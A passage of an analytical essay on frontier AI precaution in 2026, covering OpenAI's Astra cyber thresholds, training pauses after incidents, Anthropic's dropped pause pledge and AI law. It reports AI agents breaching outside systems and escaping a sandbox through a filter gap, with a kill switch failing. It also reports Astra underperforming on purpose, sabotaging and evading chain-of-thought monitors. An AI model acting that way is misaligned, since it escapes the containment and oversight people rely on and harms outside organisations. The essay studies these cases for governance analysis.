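| What OpenAI promises | Security controls, safeguards against misuse before release, and safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use | A halt to further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls |

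OpenAI tests its models for these abilities during development and before release. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends safeguards, which OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject. A committee of the board oversees the decision. Everyone with the authority to stop a model therefore works for the company or sits on its board.

### From "High" to "Critical" in seven months

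OpenAI first applied the High cyber safeguards on 5 February 2026, to its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex. The company wrote in the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High threshold, but could not rule it out. It trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing passwords. *Cyber Safety* explains that automated monitors also sent suspicious traffic to a weaker model, GPT-5.2. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* describes a trial scheme that bases access to stronger abilities for defensive work on identity and trust. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI also offered developers $10 million in credits for work on cyber defence.

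OpenAI could take all these precautions and still sell the model, so weak evidence was enough to justify them. The Critical threshold was a harder test, because OpenAI had promised to stop if a model reached it.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, a model still in development. It had reached this conclusion only the night before, and it paused the Astra work that did not meet its new security requirements while letting the rest continue. OpenAI arguably kept the promise in its framework, but that promise left the company to decide when it had done enough. Under the framework, a halt lasts only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, so the company can end one by writing the specification.

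OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed the Critical rating. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did far better on it than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two zero-days during the test. In expert-led tests, it also escaped from a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer.

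OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning. It limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers and planned to extend them later to more people doing defensive work. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compares this with Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos. Such limits are a compromise between Sunstein's concern about the downsides of precaution and the fear of misuse, because they let some defenders use the abilities while keeping them from most potential attackers.

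The limits depend on safeguards that sometimes fail. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker can keep trying, so refusals alone would not be enough. OpenAI also has other defences, such as programs that monitor for suspicious accounts.

One safeguard also became weaker. OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning they write before answering. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra can control this text better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to write anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected.

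OpenAI released Astra anyway, largely because it behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol when nobody told it to hide anything. In a test based on the Hugging Face incident, a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs and Astra in none. Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 programming tasks. This second result is less reassuring, because a model that reveals less of its reasoning might receive fewer flags without behaving any better.

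The Dukakis Institute in Boston objects that OpenAI both set the "Critical" threshold and assesses its own models against it. The institute grants that OpenAI's disclosure was unusually good and included facts against the company's own interest. The objection is stronger for the safeguards than for the model's abilities. AISI later found that Astra could take over AISI's hardest simulated network, which independently supports the view that Astra is very capable. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), AISI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, also examined Astra's alignment. But only OpenAI decided that the safeguards were good enough for release.

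### Did the precautions come before the harm?

The largest pauses of 2026 followed incidents, while most of the precautions that came first were narrower:

| Precaution | What led to it | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| February: OpenAI applies High safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex | Tests could not rule out High abilities | Before any known harm from the model |
| July and August: OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks | Its agents attacked Hugging Face in July | After harm |
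| August: Anthropic pauses riskier training environments | Its models had breached three organisations since April | After harm |
| 7 August: OpenAI pauses some Astra work | Tests could not rule out Critical abilities | Before any known harm from Astra |
| September: OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | An agent reached the internet on 20 September | After an escape, with no reported damage |
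| September: OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests found that it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | Before release |

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI immediately stopped runs in its research clusters in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. Then, for two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards) on the models it planned to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced these measures on 18 August, when the company's largest planned run was still on hold. That run restarted on 28 August. By then, the agents had also hacked four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

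OpenAI had foreseen something close to this 15 months in advance. In its 2025 framework, it warned that models with enough cyber skill and independence might bypass sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, and so undermine the company's ability to control other risks. But the company concentrated its precautions elsewhere. Before July, its monitoring did not cover every training run or test in which models used tools. The agents in the incident also lacked the usual safeguards, because OpenAI expected the sandbox to hold. In its report, OpenAI acknowledged that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

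The September incident came after OpenAI had strengthened its defences. An agent was supposed to search a stored copy of the web for information about a person. Its search tool returned irrelevant results, so it tried to reach outside search engines and eventually found a gap in the network filters that let it contact a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* quotes OpenAI's explanation that its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. According to the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the kill switch also failed. OpenAI stopped the affected run and then paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models.

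OpenAI's training pause became public on 25 September, hours after the company disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites during the summer. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that it was the company's second halt in three months. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began by OpenAI's count, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

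Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that, while training was paused, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its own research systems. The agents found weaknesses in almost every service that still had an outside connection. The company fixed these weaknesses and decided to train its frontier models without live internet access for now. In November it introduced Control Room, a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads, according to the announcements listed on OpenAI's *Safety* page.

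The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a precaution taken in advance. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had dropped plans to release the model in October. OpenAI later cited the decision in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) as an example of holding back a model when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. The decision also shows that Astra's good results in the September tests did not guarantee good behaviour in the next version. But shelving one version did not stop OpenAI from developing more capable ones, as AISI had published results for GPT-6.2 Astra by 1 December.

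Anthropic's record is similar. According to Anadolu Agency, the company disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. On 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it wrote that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. It has also delayed the pretraining of new frontier models, the long first stage of their training, by six weeks. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Anthropic said it made this decision independently of any safety incidents. If so, the delay is an unusually broad precaution, although the only evidence outsiders have for the reason is the company's own statement.

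These precautions came too late to protect Hugging Face. But the harm that worries researchers most is permanently losing control of an AI system, and that hasn't happened yet, so a pause after a small escape can still be an early precaution against it.

### A promise withdrawn

Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on published safety plans and risk reports.

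Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world could become less safe. The argument is serious, especially for a company that believes it is more careful than its rivals. But those rivals could each believe the same about themselves, in which case nobody would stop.

Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, told Time magazine that he understood the change but worried about losing fixed tripwires. Danger could then rise gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm. Vredenburgh described the same problem for a long series of releases. Another objection is that a company is most tempted to cut corners when competition is close, so a pledge that lapses then offers little protection when people need it most.

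Anthropic can fairly answer that it later delayed its training without a pledge, and that an honest policy is better than a promise it would break. But governments and rival companies can't plan around a pause that depends on how Anthropic sees the competition at the time.

### What does the law require?

Some governments now require developers to look for severe harms in advance. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and they can follow its voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. California passed its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act in 2025. New York has passed the RAISE Act, and Illinois has also passed a law.

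| Rules | What developers must foresee | Who checks | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control | The European Commission's AI Office | Duties since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| California | Catastrophes in which one incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in damage | The state's Office of Emergency Services receives reports, and the attorney general can sue | January 2026 |
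| New York | Much the same catastrophes as in California | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, and the attorney general | January 2027 |

These three sets of rules resemble what Casper and colleagues call process regulation, and none of them sets a level of danger at which a model becomes illegal. Under the EU code, a developer decides in advance which risks are acceptable and commits not to proceed if a model exceeds them. In California, large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. A developer that ignores its own framework can therefore break the law, but developers can weaken their frameworks as long as they publish the new version and explain why.

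Legal and voluntary thresholds for catastrophe can differ greatly. California's definition starts at about 50 victims, whereas OpenAI's voluntary framework mainly covers harms with thousands of victims. In a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI explains how it meets the Californian and European rules. It notes there that its voluntary framework may define catastrophic risk differently and does not depend on how much computation went into training a model.

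The penalties differ even more. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is higher. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, roughly OpenAI's annualised revenue in late 2025, 3% is $600 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

For *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) questioned 29 experts on European policy in 2024, including policymakers and researchers. The experts agreed that whether AI rules stay useful as the technology changes will depend more on practical enforcement than on the rules' technical details or scope. At most three of the 29 came from industry, so companies might see it differently. The experts also tended to think that the policies they most wanted, such as a greater role for citizens, were less likely to happen.

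California showed its willingness to enforce its laws when it sued OpenAI in November 2026. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, said that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that he also accused the company of putting growth ahead of safety. These are allegations, and that label could cover incidents of very different seriousness. Even a successful lawsuit would come after the harm, but the prospect of being sued gives other companies a reason to act earlier.

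### Calls to slow down

In July 2026 an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier* added to the calls for slower development. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate their pace, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to the first of these, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it.

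On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with the outside evaluators Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the deal falls short of Altman's pledge to match Anthropic in giving evaluators the same access as employees. They get only the access each evaluation needs. Apollo will still have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months, a great improvement on the six days that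 investigators had after the Hugging Face incident.

On 30 November OpenAI went further and proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Companies would have to show adequate safeguards before crossing each limit, and could raise the limits as safety methods improved. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the company cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards. The proposal addresses the problem that led Anthropic to drop its pledge, since a company loses less by stopping if its rivals must stop too.

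To set a common limit, companies need a shared measure. OpenAI suggested combining other tests with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. But InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies. It also misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning, the same weakness that made limits on training computation unreliable. Outsiders can't check the figures OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code. OpenAI also left open how anyone would enforce the limits.

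### The case against slowing down

Trump rejected a slowdown in September, telling reporters that the United States was "leading China by a lot" and would keep it that way. If only American companies slow down, Chinese ones could catch up, and a dangerous system might come from a developer that American regulators have no power over. This argument is strong against a long pause in one country. It is weaker against an 11-day pause to repair a leaking sandbox, and it doesn't apply to limits that both countries accept.

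Safety work is also expensive. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the work it monitors, and says that the stronger security has caused great cost and delay. Automatic checks also sometimes interrupt customers' legitimate work, including the work of people defending networks.

Defenders may lose the most from a delay, since a model that finds flaws for attackers also finds them for defenders to repair. Suppose open-weight models are five months behind the leading ones, in line with AISI's estimate. If the leading company holds back a model for two months while its competitors keep developing theirs, defenders have only three months to use it before attackers can download something similar. A restricted release avoids much of this loss, because defenders can start work before the public release. It does less for small organisations outside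 the testing programme, such as a local hospital.

These arguments show that a pause can be harmful, but not that every pause is. A pause is easier to defend if a company uses it to find and repair specific weaknesses, as OpenAI did in September. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* makes the more useful argument that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. The September incident shows the risk of relying too much on such documents, since one false assumption undermined the safety case.

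### Can publishing a danger make it worse?

Telling people about a danger is a precaution, because they can't repair a weakness or change a stolen password until they know about it. When OpenAI announced in August that Astra might be able to break into well-defended systems, it gave other organisations nearly four weeks' notice before the release. It has also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents.

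But the same information can help someone do harm. Nick Bostrom calls this an information hazard, a risk that comes from spreading true information. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022) describes how Urbina and colleagues changed a drug-design program to look for toxic molecules instead. In under six hours it proposed 40,000, including the nerve agent VX. They published the warning without a list of the molecules.

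That is a sensible way to divide the information, because policymakers need to know that such a program can be used to cause harm, but they don't need the instructions. Computer security has a similar custom, in which people who find a flaw tell the software's makers first so that they can fix it before attackers learn of it. OpenAI said it was doing this with the two zero-days that Astra used in its tests.

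Separating what to publish from what to withhold is harder when the warning itself would help an attacker. Urbina and colleagues could not report that the method worked without also informing anyone who might want to copy it. Similarly, OpenAI's report that Astra can sometimes evade its monitors helps other researchers look for better ones, but it also helps malicious users work out where to try. Keeping such a finding secret would protect people only if attackers were unlikely to discover it themselves, and it would leave everyone else relying on a safeguard that doesn't fully work.

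Secrecy can also protect a company's reputation instead of the public. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI tries to distinguish between these purposes. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the gaps affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish something it learns only from talking to employees unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can tell readers about the refusal.
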